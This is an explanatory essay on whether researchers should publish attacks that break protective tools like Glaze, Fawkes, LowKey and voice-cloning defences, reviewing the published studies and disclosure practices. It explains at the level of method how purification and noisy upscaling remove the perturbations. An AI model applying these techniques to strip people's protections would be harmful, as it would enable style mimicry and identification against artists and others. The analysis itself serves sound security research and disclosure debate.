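# Publishing attacks on protective tools that vulnerable people rely on

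## What protective tools do and who depends on them

A protective tool is software that people use to limit the harm others could do with their images, voice, data or communications, or to recognise AI-generated content. Illustrators use these tools against programs that copy their style, people who speak publicly use them against voice cloning, and dissidents use them against governments. Security researchers examine these tools and often break them. A break is a demonstration that a tool fails against an attack that a misuser (the person or organisation the tool is meant to stop) could carry out. Researchers who find a break must decide whether to publish it, when, and in how much detail.

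An illustrator who lives on commissions might run every painting through a program before uploading it. The program makes changes too small for most viewers to notice, which she hopes will spoil any attempt to train an image model on her style. If a researcher finds two years later that ordinary software can remove the changes, the paintings will already be on her own site, a couple of platforms and very likely strangers' hard drives. Neither publishing the finding nor withholding it would protect the copies already downloaded. Publishing would warn her not to rely on the program for new paintings, but it would also show people who had given up on copying her style that they could try again. If the researcher stays silent, the illustrator will keep uploading her work, and a copyist may still find the method independently.

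Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI 'Poison' into Their Art. Here's How It Works* describes Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator of book covers and games, who runs each piece through two protective tools before posting it online. This can take hours for a single image.

### Perturbations on images and voices

The program in the example adds a protective perturbation, a small change to an image or recording that people hardly notice and that makes AI models misread it. For artists, the harm is style mimicry, in which someone trains a general image model a little further on samples of one artist's work to produce new pictures in that artist's style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the best-known tool against mimicry, reported that about twenty pictures and less than twenty minutes on a cheap graphics card were enough to do this.

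In 2022, the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski searched for his own name and found imitations of his work. He described them to a meeting of artists as "fake works, signed by my name," according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025). More recently, ChatGPT has been putting real cartoonists' signatures on imitation New Yorker cartoons, according to May (2026) in *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well*.

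Artists can't easily avoid this by taking their work offline, because clients find them through what they post. More than 95% of the artists whom Shan and colleagues surveyed put their art online. Of those, 53% had cut back or expected to, and over half of that group thought doing so would significantly hurt their careers. These artists need a tool that lets them keep posting. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a later survey of 203 artists, found that 83% had taken some measure against AI, and that 71% of these used Glaze. Two of the researchers also built Glaze, and the survey recruited through artists' own networks, so the share among artists at large is probably lower. Still, the University of Cambridge put downloads of Glaze and its sister tool Nightshade at almost nine million in June 2025. Nightshade goes further than Glaze by trying to corrupt the models that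 train on an image, so that a request for a car might produce something like a cow. If the protection fails, the artist loses commissions to copies of her work, and the copies crowd her out of search results.

The harm from voice cloning is mostly fraud and impersonation. A few seconds of speech are enough for a convincing clone, according to Scientific American's *How To Keep AI From Stealing the Sound of Your Voice*, so anyone who leaves voice messages has already supplied the material. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which scammers posed as a company's finance chief on a call and an employee transferred $25 million. AntiFake, a tool from Washington University in St. Louis, alters a recording so that cloning software has trouble extracting the characteristics of the voice, according to the university's *Defending your voice against deepfakes*. People who must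 speak in public, such as reporters, podcasters, executives and activists, have the most reason to use a tool like this. But when it fails, the person harmed may be someone else, such as the employee on the phone, who never chose the tool and does not know whether the person being impersonated used one.

### Detectors and watermarks

A deepfake detector analyzes a file or a live call and estimates whether a person or a machine produced it, without changing the original image or voice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, held a competition for ideas against voice cloning. The top submissions listed in the FTC's *The Challenge* include AI Detect, a detector for consumer and business devices from the small firm OmniSpeech, and DeFake, a perturbation method from the researcher behind AntiFake.

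Newsrooms use deepfake detectors to check footage, banks use them to check callers, and a woman whose face someone has put into a sexual video may need one to persuade a platform that the video is fake. If a detector misses a fake, the bank pays out or the video stays up. Detectors can also flag a genuine recording as synthetic, which can help an official who was caught on tape discredit the recording. Often the person harmed by the error did not run the detector and never sees its score.

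A watermark is a hidden signal that a company's software places in AI-made content so that a detector can recognise it later. Google's SynthID is a prominent example. Detection then doesn't depend on guesswork, but this works only if the company that runs the generator cooperates. Platforms and readers rely on watermarks to learn where a picture came from. Someone who removes the signal can circulate a fake without a label, and someone who can forge it can mark a dissident's authentic photograph of a beating as AI-made. Removal has become easier. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) include watermarks among the protections that general-purpose image models can strip out, in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*.

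### How a perturbation works

An image model converts each picture into a long list of numbers, called its features, and compares those lists rather than the pixels themselves. Pictures with similar content and style have similar features. The conversion is sensitive to some pixel patterns that people don't notice. In the Scientific American article on artists, Micah Goldblum, a computer scientist who has built tools of this kind, compares the effect to an optical illusion. A perturbation uses such patterns to change the features a lot while barely changing how the picture looks.

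In Glaze this takes three steps. The program picks a target style T that lies well away from the artist's own. It then uses an existing model to repaint the artwork x in that style, which gives a guide image Ω(x, T) with the same subject and composition. Last, it searches for a change δ that solves

minimise distance( Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T)) ), subject to |δ| < p

where Φ is the conversion into features, |δ| measures how visible the change is, and p is the most visibility the artist will tolerate. The guide image matters because p is small. Since it differs from the original mainly in style, the search does not waste its allowance on altering objects or layout. A mimic who trains on the treated pictures gets a model that links the artist's name to a blend of her style and the target. More than 92% of the artists in the study found the changes small enough to accept. A larger p would give stronger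 protection and an uglier picture, and some artists already notice the marks; Zakuga calls them a "necessary sacrifice".

Voice tools apply the same principle to a speaker's characteristics instead of style. According to Fan and colleagues, listeners should hear the same person in the protected recording as in the original, but a clone made from the protected recording should fool neither human listeners nor automatic speaker verification. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026), a more recent voice tool, focuses on automatic verification and is meant to make a system reject the clone when comparing it with the victim's enrolled voice. The attacker's task is easier because, depending on the crime, fooling either people or the verification system is enough.

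### Why purification can undo it

Purification means processing an image or recording to remove a perturbation while keeping the content. It is possible because people must hardly notice the perturbation for the tool to be bearable to use. Any process that preserves what people notice and rebuilds the rest will therefore tend to remove the perturbation while keeping everything the misuser wants. Modern image generators do roughly that. They compress a picture to its perceptually important parts and then regenerate it, and because they have trained on enormous collections of ordinary pictures, the result looks like an ordinary picture. Pleimling and colleagues offer this as the reason general models work so well as removers.

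An attack can remove some of the protection without removing all of it. Fan and colleagues found that existing purification methods neutralised a considerable part of the perturbation on speech but also distorted the speaker's features, which made the clones worse. Readers who are told that "the protection can be removed" therefore need to know how good the resulting forgery is, since it may be only slightly better than before or as good as if the tool had never been used.

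How well a tool performs in a test also depends on the attacker assumed in the test. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. A tool may work well against a mimic who doesn't suspect it is there and fail at once against one who adapts. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, noted that most of the tools they examined were claimed to withstand simple image processing, but that minor variations on that processing defeated them. Testing practices have only partly changed. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026), a November study on predicting protection for individual artworks, acknowledges that an imitator may use purification, but tests it only in separate runs on 100 artworks, not in the main experiments.

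Even a tool maker who anticipates every current attack is at a disadvantage, because the artist has to choose her perturbation before she uploads. The misuser has a second-mover advantage: he can download the file and attack it years later with whatever methods exist by then. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) make this argument most clearly, for photographs of faces, in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. A company that scrapes treated photos can wait for better recognition models and run them on the old files. The paper concludes that there will be no arms race, because a user's later defenses can't protect the photos she has already posted.

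Attackers and defenders don't move in the same order for every tool. A forger can test a fake video against a detector before releasing it, but can't change the file after release. The detector's maker can improve the software and run it again on that file a year later. Watermarks are more like perturbations. The generator adds the signal when it makes the image, and anyone who wants to remove it can take their time.

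### Four properties that separate the cases

How much a publication can help or harm depends partly on whether the tool's maker can repair it. Some makers can, at least for a while. Hönig and colleagues told the tool makers before publishing, a practice known in software security as coordinated disclosure, and Glaze's makers changed version 2.1 in response. Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* now offers version 2.2. If the whole approach is weak, though, a new version may stop only the attack that prompted it. Pleimling and colleagues tried to make two different protection schemes resist their own remover, but it still removed the protections.

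Past uses of a protective tool can stay exposed after the tool is repaired. When a browser maker fixes a flaw, the update protects everyone who installs it, but an artist who installs a new version of a perturbation tool protects only her future paintings. She can treat the old ones again and replace them, but earlier copies may survive in archives and private collections, as Hönig and colleagues point out. Partial protection may still help, since Shan and colleagues found that 87% of artists still rated the protection successful when only a quarter of an artist's online work carried it. But that result assumes a mimic who trains on everything, and one who can tell the old files from the new, perhaps just by the upload date, can leave the new ones out.

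The value of a warning depends on whether users have an alternative. Artists have a few weak ones. They can stop posting, or post only small, low-resolution copies. They can also add a robots.txt file to their website, which asks automated crawlers to stay away, but 59% of the artists in the survey by Liu and colleagues had never heard of it, and only one of the eight most common hosting options let customers edit the file. Most large AI companies obey such requests, but someone who saves twenty pictures by hand to mimic an artist has no reason to look at them. A radio reporter worried about voice cloning has even fewer options, because her job requires her to publish her voice.

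Misusers may already have the means to defeat protective tools. Hönig and colleagues relied mostly on techniques older than the tools they defeated, and infer that forgers could have bypassed the protections from the first day. Pleimling and colleagues found that a single method worked against six protection schemes when used by someone who didn't know how any of them worked, and that more capable models removed more of the protection. But a would-be mimic may have all the necessary software without knowing that it works on protected paintings or thinking to try it.

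### False security and uplift

One worry about staying silent about a tool's flaws is false security, where users take more risks because they believe the tool protects them better than it does. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe people who trust the perturbation enough to post photos they would otherwise have kept offline, and who end up with less privacy than if the tool had not existed. Hönig and colleagues make the same argument about artists. Users have trouble correcting this belief on their own because nothing visible happens when a perturbation fails. An artist cannot inspect the mimic's model, and the tools give her no way to check how vulnerable her particular style is.

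It is uncertain how many users have a false sense of safety. The Glaze website warns that the tool is "not a permanent solution" and that a future algorithm could expose art it once protected, but the site also says that screenshots, cropping, compression and added noise do not break the protection. Some users understand that the protection may fail. Zakuga, for example, calls the two tools "the best solution we have now." Such a user may post the same work with or without the warning.

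The worry about publishing an attack is uplift, the added ability it gives misusers. A paper that compares several attacks saves misusers trial and error, and released code lets them run an attack with much less skill. Glaze's makers made the program free but kept its source code closed "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". Uplift also spreads more easily than a warning does. One misuser who reads the paper can turn the method into a program and share it, while a warning has to reach each artist separately, including those who downloaded the tool years ago and have not visited its website since.

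## Fawkes and LowKey: hiding faces from recognition systems

In the summer of 2020, the University of Chicago lab that later made Glaze released Fawkes, a free program for people who did not want strangers to identify them from their photos. Its makers were worried about Clearview AI, which had copied more than three billion photos from the internet and built a face search engine from them.

Wenger, Shan and colleagues explain in *SoK* that a face recognition system keeps a reference database of photos with names attached. It converts each photo into features. When it receives a new picture, perhaps from a street camera, it converts that too and returns the name attached to the closest match. The person on the street can't control the camera's picture, but she can alter the photos she posts so that the features stored under her name no longer match her face.

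### What the two tools promised

In the launch text for Fawkes, reproduced in Donestech's *Image "Cloaking" for Personal Privacy*, the team called the tool "100% effective" against the recognition services of Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese firm Megvii, and said that neither people nor machines could easily detect its changes to images. The program had nearly 100,000 downloads by early August 2020, according to the University of Chicago's computer science department. It had 500,000 by April 2021 and more than 840,000 by May 2022, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026).

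LowKey followed in January 2021 as a web tool, so users didn't have to install anything. Fawkes pulls the features of a photo towards those of another person, much as Glaze does with style. LowKey pushes them as far as it can from where they started. In simplified form, it looks for an altered photo x′ that solves

maximise average over i of ‖ fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′) ‖² − α · V(x, x′)

where x is the original, fᵢ is the conversion into features by the i-th recognition model, V measures the visible difference, and α sets how much that difference counts. LowKey averages over several models because a user can't know which one a misuser runs.

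In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) tested both tools on commercial services with photos of 530 celebrities, treating 100 of them as users. The table gives the share of new, unaltered photos that each service matched to the right person.

| Photos in the database | Amazon, closest match | Amazon, 50 closest matches | Microsoft, closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
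| Altered with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Altered with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Police often work from a list of candidates, and Fawkes made almost no difference to whether a person appeared on it. Cherepanova and colleagues noted that the Fawkes team had tested the commercial services with a database of only 50 images. Cherepanova's team had a rival tool to promote, but Janssen and Carton (2021), two network engineering students, did not, and they reported the same month that Fawkes did not work at any strength in their tests on Microsoft's service. Anyone who followed the research could have known by then that the launch claim was wrong.

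### A misuser who studies the tool

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued in June 2021 that no tool like Fawkes or LowKey could work for long. Their main experiments used FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They picked one celebrity as the user, altered all of that person's "online" photos with one of the two tools, left everyone else's unchanged, and had a recognition model name the person in new pictures. They repeated this with 20 different celebrities. The tools worked against an ordinary model, which got 8% of the pictures wrong for people without protection and 55 to 77% wrong for people with it.

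The researchers then considered a misuser who adapts to the tool. Since anyone could run Fawkes or LowKey, a face recognition company could put a public collection of faces through the tool and train its own model to produce similar features for the original and altered versions of each photo. When the researchers did this with half of the celebrities, the model also recognized the others despite the perturbations. Its error rate for people who had protected their photos was no higher than for the average person. The result held on a second collection, PubFig, with 11,000 photos of 150 celebrities.

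Ten months earlier, Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, had similarly suggested that the company could use Fawkes to make its own model better at reading altered photos. Capetowner's *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition* (2020) reports this suggestion, along with his claim that he tried altered photos on the company's app and they did not interfere with it. That claim suited the company, and outsiders could not check it. Ben Zhao, one of the professors behind Fawkes, replied through UChicago CS that training a model this way "does not work against a poisoning attack", because the company would not know which of a person's photos were altered.

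The experiment answers Zhao's objection. A company doesn't need to sort the photos it has scraped if it can perturb photos itself and train a model on them that also recognizes people in the scraped photos. Training a model to withstand perturbations is usually hard because the opponent can study the trained model and adjust the perturbations. Here the user has already posted her photos and can't change them.

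The altered photos were also easy to detect. A detector that the researchers trained on altered and unaltered photos found 99.8% of the altered ones, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered. A company could use such a detector to discard the altered photos and keep any clean ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also raise the possibility that police would take an interest in people because they had tried to hide.

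### A misuser who only waits

The other misuser in the paper simply waits, and may never have heard of Fawkes. A routine upgrade to a newer recognition model is enough to defeat the tool's protection.

The researchers ran the altered photos through seven recognition models, from oldest to newest, none of which had been trained to resist the tools. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only for the model its makers had used to compute the perturbations. Version 1.0, released in April 2021, fooled the model it targeted every time and also worked on other established models, but it failed against MagFace, a method published the month before.

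LowKey also worked against MagFace. It failed against a face recognition model that the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI had released in the same month as LowKey. The CLIP-based model made mistakes on 16% of pictures of LowKey users, compared with about 8% of pictures of everyone else.

The LowKey result is weaker evidence than the Fawkes result that a company could defeat these tools by waiting for better models. The researchers knew of no face recognition system based on CLIP, and they chose CLIP partly because it was known to be robust. When they first tuned it for faces, its accuracy rose above 95% but it lost most of its resistance to LowKey. They restored that resistance by blending the tuned model with the original. A company that upgraded only for accuracy might have stayed vulnerable to LowKey for some time.

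An experiment on ordinary object recognition covers a longer period. The researchers altered images to fool four models from 2015, and the models' accuracy fell from 93% to zero, counting an answer as correct if it was among the top five guesses. On the same altered images, another model from the end of 2015 scored 36%, and one from October 2020 scored 86%. Progress in between was uneven, but the alterations became less effective without anyone having to target them.

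Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the contest as a game in rounds. In each round the user posts new photos, altered with the best tool available at the time, and the company adds them to its collection. If the company later obtains a model that resists every perturbation from earlier rounds, it can build its database from those earlier photos alone and ignore whatever the user posts afterwards, however good her new tool is. The company loses little accuracy by doing this because faces change slowly, and a model trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognise that person at 30.

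The researchers checked this with a user who had altered half her photos with the old Fawkes and half with version 1.0. The model that version 1.0 had fooled every time now misidentified only 6% of her photos. A single unaltered photo online was also enough to defeat the protection, and most people had posted many before Fawkes existed.

The Fawkes team had expected protection to depend on the balance between altered and unaltered photos. Shawn Shan, who led the project with Emily Wenger, told UChicago CS that people with many old photos online could "release even more images of themselves, all cloaked". This makes sense if the system learns a general impression of a person from all her photos, as the team assumed. But a system that looks for the closest match needs only one good photo. Someone who followed the advice would have released more pictures of her face, and the protection might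 have lasted only until the company's next upgrade.

### What silence could have protected

If a tool fails only against misusers who study it, a researcher who keeps quiet may preserve the protection until a misuser has the same idea. But a misuser can defeat Fawkes and LowKey by waiting for the next recognition model, which will expose the old photos whether or not anyone publishes. Silence can at best delay the loss of protection, and unless someone warns users, they will meanwhile keep adding photos in which the new model can identify them.

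Publication gave some help to people running recognition systems. The paper showed that they could defeat the tools by adapting to them, and the researchers released the code for their experiments. Clearview had little to learn from this, since its chief executive had already described the approach in public. A smaller operator might have saved some work. Wenger and colleagues note that practically anyone with a powerful laptop and a set of images can build a recognition system. But such an operator could also have got much of the benefit by downloading a newer model, without reading about Fawkes.

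The benefit of keeping an attack secret depends on how soon ordinary progress in face recognition would defeat the tool anyway. For Fawkes, that happened about eight months after its first release. If a tool would probably withstand everything except one obscure attack for ten years, keeping that attack secret might protect its users for most of that time, which would matter a great deal to someone hiding from a violent former partner. A researcher can get some idea of which case applies by testing the tool on models newer than the ones its makers used.

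### How the Fawkes team responded

The team had run into the problem before the paper came out. In early 2021 it noticed that some altered photos no longer fooled Microsoft's service. It had trouble telling whether Microsoft had simply changed its algorithm or whether the model had processed so many Fawkes photos that it learned to identify the people in them. "We don't know what happened," Wenger said in Behance's *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*. BGR, however, reports that the researchers described the episode as evidence of training against Fawkes.

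The Fawkes team released an update that worked against Microsoft again, and Wenger called the contest a "cat-and-mouse arms race". According to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), version 1.0 used a more recent recognition model and chose at random among models when computing each perturbation. Randomness can help against a misuser who studies the tool if each user's random choices are secret and differ enough that training on one person's photos doesn't help defeat another's protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that no existing tool achieved this, and noted that even a tool that did would fail against a misuser who waits for better recognition models.

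In later work, the Fawkes team largely accepted the argument. Wenger and colleagues cite the 2021 paper, write that no current tool gives lasting protection, and acknowledge that "even passive improvements" in recognition can defeat a tool. The criticism also influenced how the lab tested its next tool, Glaze. In *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, Shan (2025) reports that Glaze stayed effective against the same kind of adaptive training.

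Ordinary users seem to have heard much less of this. Fawkes was last updated in May 2022 but was still available for download in early 2026, when BGR recommended it to readers and quoted the "100% effective" claim from its launch. BGR cautioned that the tool might not work against newer AI but didn't mention the 2021 paper. It suggested that readers show a chatbot the original and altered photos and ask whether they were of the same person. The result would be weak evidence of how well the tool works against a company's face database, and no evidence of how well it will work against the model the company uses next year.

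### Whether a temporary obstacle is worth having

Zhao also made a more modest case for Fawkes, telling UChicago CS that it "evens the playing field just a little bit". UChicago CS quotes Wenger making a similar case: "Let's give people some power that they didn't have before." The team hoped that Fawkes would make recognition without consent harder and more expensive, even if companies found ways around it.

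Delaying identification can be useful. LowKey protected almost all its users from being identified by Amazon's service in early 2021, and a woman who walks past a shop camera may care mostly about whether the shop can identify her that day. A delay is less useful when someone keeps the footage. Police who fail to identify a protester, for example, can run the same picture again after their next software upgrade.

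I'd expect the extra cost to companies to be small.

A company could run its most accurate model first and use a more robust one only when the first returns no confident match. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this arrangement, fewer than 2% of ordinary photos had to go through both models, and overall accuracy was at least as good as with the best single model. Once a company has a robust model, it can also reprocess every photo it has stored, so each additional Fawkes user adds little expense.

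The tools most help people who would have posted their photos anyway, have no unaltered ones online, and face a company that uses an older recognition model. There are probably few such people, since Wenger and colleagues think it likely that recognition databases already hold at least one unaltered photo of a typical internet user. They also warn that if a tool causes a system to return someone else's name, police may arrest the wrong person.

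Where the delay is valuable, users can still benefit from it without being misled. Someone who knows the protection may last only months can use the tool for photos she has to post and keep the others offline. Publishing an attack might shorten the delay by prompting a company to upgrade sooner, but the companies with the most to gain were already paying attention to Fawkes.

The two groups disagreed about what else could protect people. The Fawkes team predicted in its launch text, as Donestech reproduces it, that regulation would have a "negligible impact" on private organisations, individuals and foreign states. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that legislation was the only hope, because a law can restrict what a company does with photos it already holds. Wenger and colleagues later looked to the platforms, which can limit scraping and protect pictures posted by a person's friends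 as well as her own.

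## Glaze and the 2024 noisy upscaling attack

Glaze grew out of an email about Fawkes. Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator, had found Fawkes while looking for a way to protect photos of herself, and in 2022 she asked the Chicago lab whether the tool could protect her art too. Chicago magazine reports that it couldn't, but that she told the team about an online meeting where artists would discuss image generators. Ben Zhao attended and offered to help. The lab released Glaze as a free download in March 2023, four months after the meeting.

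Glaze shifts a picture's features towards those of another style, so that a model trained on it to mimic the artist learns the wrong style. The Glaze website gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that looks unchanged to people after glazing but has features like those of an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock.

Glaze works only if the model has to learn the style from the treated pictures. The Glaze team warns on its website that the tool does little or nothing for styles that base models have already learned, such as impressionism, Van Gogh's paintings or popular kinds of anime. The first two attempts to break Glaze are therefore hard to interpret, because both relied on famous painters.

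### Spawning and IMPRESS

The first attempt to defeat Glaze took less than an hour, according to Spawning's *We tested Glaze art cloaking* (2023). Spawning was promoting a competing scheme that let artists opt their work out of AI training. Its staff ran eight paintings by Salvador Dalí through Glaze, processed copies to remove the perturbation, and trained one model on the glazed versions and another on the cleaned ones. Judging by eye, they found that the model trained on cleaned images clearly conveyed Dalí's style. But they thought the other model's pictures looked like Dalí too, and they trained no model on the original paintings for comparison, so the test can't show how much protection Glaze had provided or how much of it they had removed.

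Spawning sent its findings to the Glaze team and announced the result without explaining the method. It expected people with worse intentions to work out the method soon.

IMPRESS, a purification method that researchers presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in late 2023, exploits a side effect of Glaze's perturbation. When an image model compresses and rebuilds a picture, the result is less accurate if the picture has been treated with Glaze. IMPRESS looks for a further small change that lets the model rebuild the treated picture as accurately as an ordinary one. The researchers assumed that this would also restore the picture's original features, but nothing guarantees it.

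The Glaze team tested the IMPRESS code and criticized the method in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They objected that the IMPRESS paper had concentrated on painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, while the people who need Glaze are living artists whose styles the base model has not learned. They found that the method also blurred pictures that had never been through Glaze. They also rejected the paper's measure of success, whether an automatic classifier put the imitation in the right genre, because a very poor cubist painting still counts as cubist. The team had used this kind of measure itself until October 2023.

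These objections were fair, although the reply supported them with only a few side-by-side pictures, from two living artists and two nineteenth-century painters, and included no count of viewers' opinions. The next group of attackers could also learn from the objections that a convincing test would need living artists and human judges.

In their reply, Shan and colleagues also wondered whether attempts to remove Glaze might violate US copyright law, which prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A researcher planning to release a removal program could take this as a warning, but the team presented it as an open question and thanked the IMPRESS researchers for sharing their code and discussing the attack before publication.

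### How the 2024 test worked

Hönig and colleagues, from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, published their attack in June 2024 and presented it at ICLR the following year. Before they tried to defeat Glaze, they noticed that it performed much worse than its makers had reported. They were training their imitating model with a standard public script. The Glaze team sent them the script from its own evaluation, which used an older image model than the one named in the Glaze paper. That script produced substantially worse imitations even of unprotected art, and a weak imitator makes protection look better than it is.

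The researchers tested Glaze alongside two similar tools. Mist also shifts a picture's features, but towards those of an unrelated image instead of another style. Anti-DreamBooth, designed to prevent fake pictures of particular people, targets a different part of the image generator. Generators of this kind learn by predicting the noise added to a picture, and Anti-DreamBooth searches for perturbations that make those predictions as wrong as possible.

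The imagined forger had only protected pictures of the artist's work to learn from. This favours the tools, since most artists have some unprotected work online. Against each tool the researchers tried four methods:

- Gaussian noising adds a small amount of random noise to each picture.
- DiffPure, an older purification method, adds noise and then uses an image generator to take it out again.
- IMPRESS++ is a strengthened version of IMPRESS, and the only one of the four that needs access to the inner workings of the imitating model.
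- Noisy upscaling adds noise and then enlarges the picture with a model that fills in the missing detail.

Noisy upscaling was a small change to a method the Glaze team had already tried, with added noise in place of compression. The team had compressed pictures before enlarging them and reported that the protection survived. Hönig and colleagues found that the enlarging model magnified the flaws left by compression. But the model was good at removing noise because its developers had trained it on noisy pictures. Adding noise alone leaves the perturbation in place, and enlarging alone mostly preserves it, but when the noise is added first, the model removes the perturbation along with the noise.

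The test covered ten artists, five historical and five living. The researchers checked that the base model could not already imitate the living ones. For each artist, they trained models on 18 pictures and used them to generate images from ten prompts. They recruited annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to compare pairs of images, one from a model trained on an artist's protected art and the other from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected art. Five people judged each pair, choosing the image of higher quality and, separately, the one that better fitted the artist's style.

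For one artist, one tool and one method, the measure is

success rate = votes for the imitation made from protected art / (10 prompts × 5 annotators)

Suppose annotators compare imitations of a painter made from her Glaze-protected art with imitations made from her unprotected art. If 20 of their 50 votes go to the images made from protected art, the success rate is 40%. A rate of 50% would mean that the protection made no visible difference, and a rate near zero would mean that it nearly always spoiled the imitation. A rate of 40% therefore means that the protection lowered the forger's success rate by 10 of a possible 50 percentage points, not that four in ten forgeries succeed.

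With only 50 votes per artist, chance can easily move the rate by seven points in either direction, so a single artist's 40% is hard to distinguish from 50%. The averages over all ten artists are more reliable because each is based on 500 votes.

### What the annotators preferred

The table gives average success rates for quality and style. "Best of four" uses whichever of the four methods did best on each image.

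| Tool | No circumvention, quality / style | Noisy upscaling, quality / style | Best of four, quality / style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | 22.2% / 30.8% | 39.4% / 41.6% | 56.6% / 51.2% |
| Mist | 9.0% / 19.4% | 42.8% / 44.2% | 62.0% / 53.4% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% / 21.8% | 45.0% / 44.0% | 56.6% / 52.4% |

Hönig and colleagues reported that when the forger made no attempt to get around Glaze, imitations of protected art won 30% of comparisons with imitations of unprotected art. The original Glaze evaluation implied a rate of at most 10%. In that evaluation, imitations of unprotected art failed 4% of the time and imitations of protected art succeeded 6% of the time. An imitation of protected art could have won a comparison only if it succeeded or the imitation of unprotected art failed.

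Still, 30% is well below 50%, so Glaze did hinder a forger who trained on the pictures as they were, and Mist and Anti-DreamBooth hindered that forger more. Noisy upscaling removed most of this benefit, with a median success rate above 40% against each tool. IMPRESS++, a more complicated attack, did no better.

Across the three tools, noisy upscaling succeeded 43.5% of the time for living artists, whom Glaze was meant to help, and 42.2% of the time for historical ones. The Glaze team's main complaint about IMPRESS therefore does not apply to this attack.

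The best-of-four figures need more caution. They exceed 50% for every tool, which taken literally would mean that protected art gave better imitations than unprotected art. One reason, which the researchers point out, is that the forger gets four attempts and the comparison model only one. Chance probably inflates the figures too, because the annotators' votes seem to have both picked the best method and scored it, and the highest of four noisy scores tends to be too high. Taking the best of four is reasonable, since a real forger can also make several versions and keep the one that looks best, but the figures don't establish that the protection had vanished.

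The results also varied widely between artists, which the averages don't show. When nothing was done to circumvent Glaze, imitations of the Art Nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha made from protected art won 40% of the quality votes and 48% of the style votes, so Glaze barely protected his style. For one of the living artists, both figures were 8%, and noisy upscaling raised them only to 12% for quality and 30% for style. The attack tended to do worst on artists whom the model imitated badly to begin with.

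Most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to join a study that would expose the limits of tools they used. A few looked at imitations of their own work and agreed that the attack had succeeded, but there were too few for a statistical result. The researchers therefore relied on lay people to judge the imitations, although the Glaze team had already argued in its reply to IMPRESS that such annotators often lack the expertise to judge mimicry. The researchers screened out anyone who got more than a fifth of the control questions wrong. They also argued that lay people are potential buyers, so an imitation that satisfies them can cost an artist money. That argument is convincing for prints and portraits sold online, but less so for an illustrator whose commissions come from art directors, who may notice things the annotators missed.

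### Telling the tool makers

The researchers gave the makers of the three tools advance notice. The Mist team pointed them to a new version, and Glaze had meanwhile reached version 2.0. The annotators had judged Glaze 1.1.1, so the researchers repeated part of the experiment on both new releases with one artist, Stas Voloshin, who draws in a cartoon style and had agreed to let them show his work. They inspected the results by eye and concluded that noisy upscaling still worked on both.

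In its published response, the Glaze team thanked the researchers for their rigorous testing and advance notice, and confirmed that the attack significantly damaged the protection in version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. The team had first built its own copy of the attack from the paper's description, and that copy often left pictures badly degraded. After the researchers sent their code, the team acknowledged that it produced better images. Sharing code privately avoids the risk that a tool maker will test a weaker version of an attack, built from a description alone, and conclude that the tool is safer than it is.

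Glaze 2.1 came out on the day of the response. The team described the changes as "short term tweaks" and said it was planning a stronger update. It published sample images but no success rates, and warned that results still varied a good deal between styles. Hönig and colleagues wrote that 2.1 protects against the specific attacks in their paper, but reported no test of it. Artists deciding whether to rely on 2.1 therefore had no figure to compare with the 40% for the old version.

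The researchers also released their code. They believed that even unskilled forgers could have bypassed the tools from the start, in which case the release added little risk. That is less certain given that the Glaze team, which specialises in this field, had tested a close relative of noisy upscaling and concluded that Glaze withstood it. A forger who read the Glaze paper would have thought that upscaling didn't work. The new paper corrected that impression, and the code saved forgers the work of assembling the attack themselves.

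On the other hand, forgers could have made some progress without the published attack. Random noise alone, which needs no second model, raised the success rate against Glaze from 22.2% to 29.6% for quality and from 30.8% to 35.4% for style. Spawning had also found a way past Glaze within an hour, if its account is right. Publication probably gave real help to copyists who had tried Glaze-protected art, got poor results and given up, but much less to anyone willing to experiment for an afternoon.

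### Whether the attack ruins the art

The two groups disagreed about what noisy upscaling does to a picture. The Glaze team compared it to firing many small pellets at an image and letting a generator fill in the holes. They argued that as the attack removes more of the protection, it also replaces more of the original brushwork with generated approximations, leaving less of the artist's style to copy. They reported that the damage was worst in faces, textured art and high-contrast art.

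Hönig and colleagues ran a small test of whether noisy upscaling damages the artwork itself. They took twelve original, unprotected works, two each by six of the artists, ran them through noisy upscaling, and asked annotators to compare the results with the originals. Annotators preferred the processed version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style. This is evidence against serious damage in general, but twelve pictures can't rule it out for heavily textured work, and lay annotators may not notice lost brushwork.

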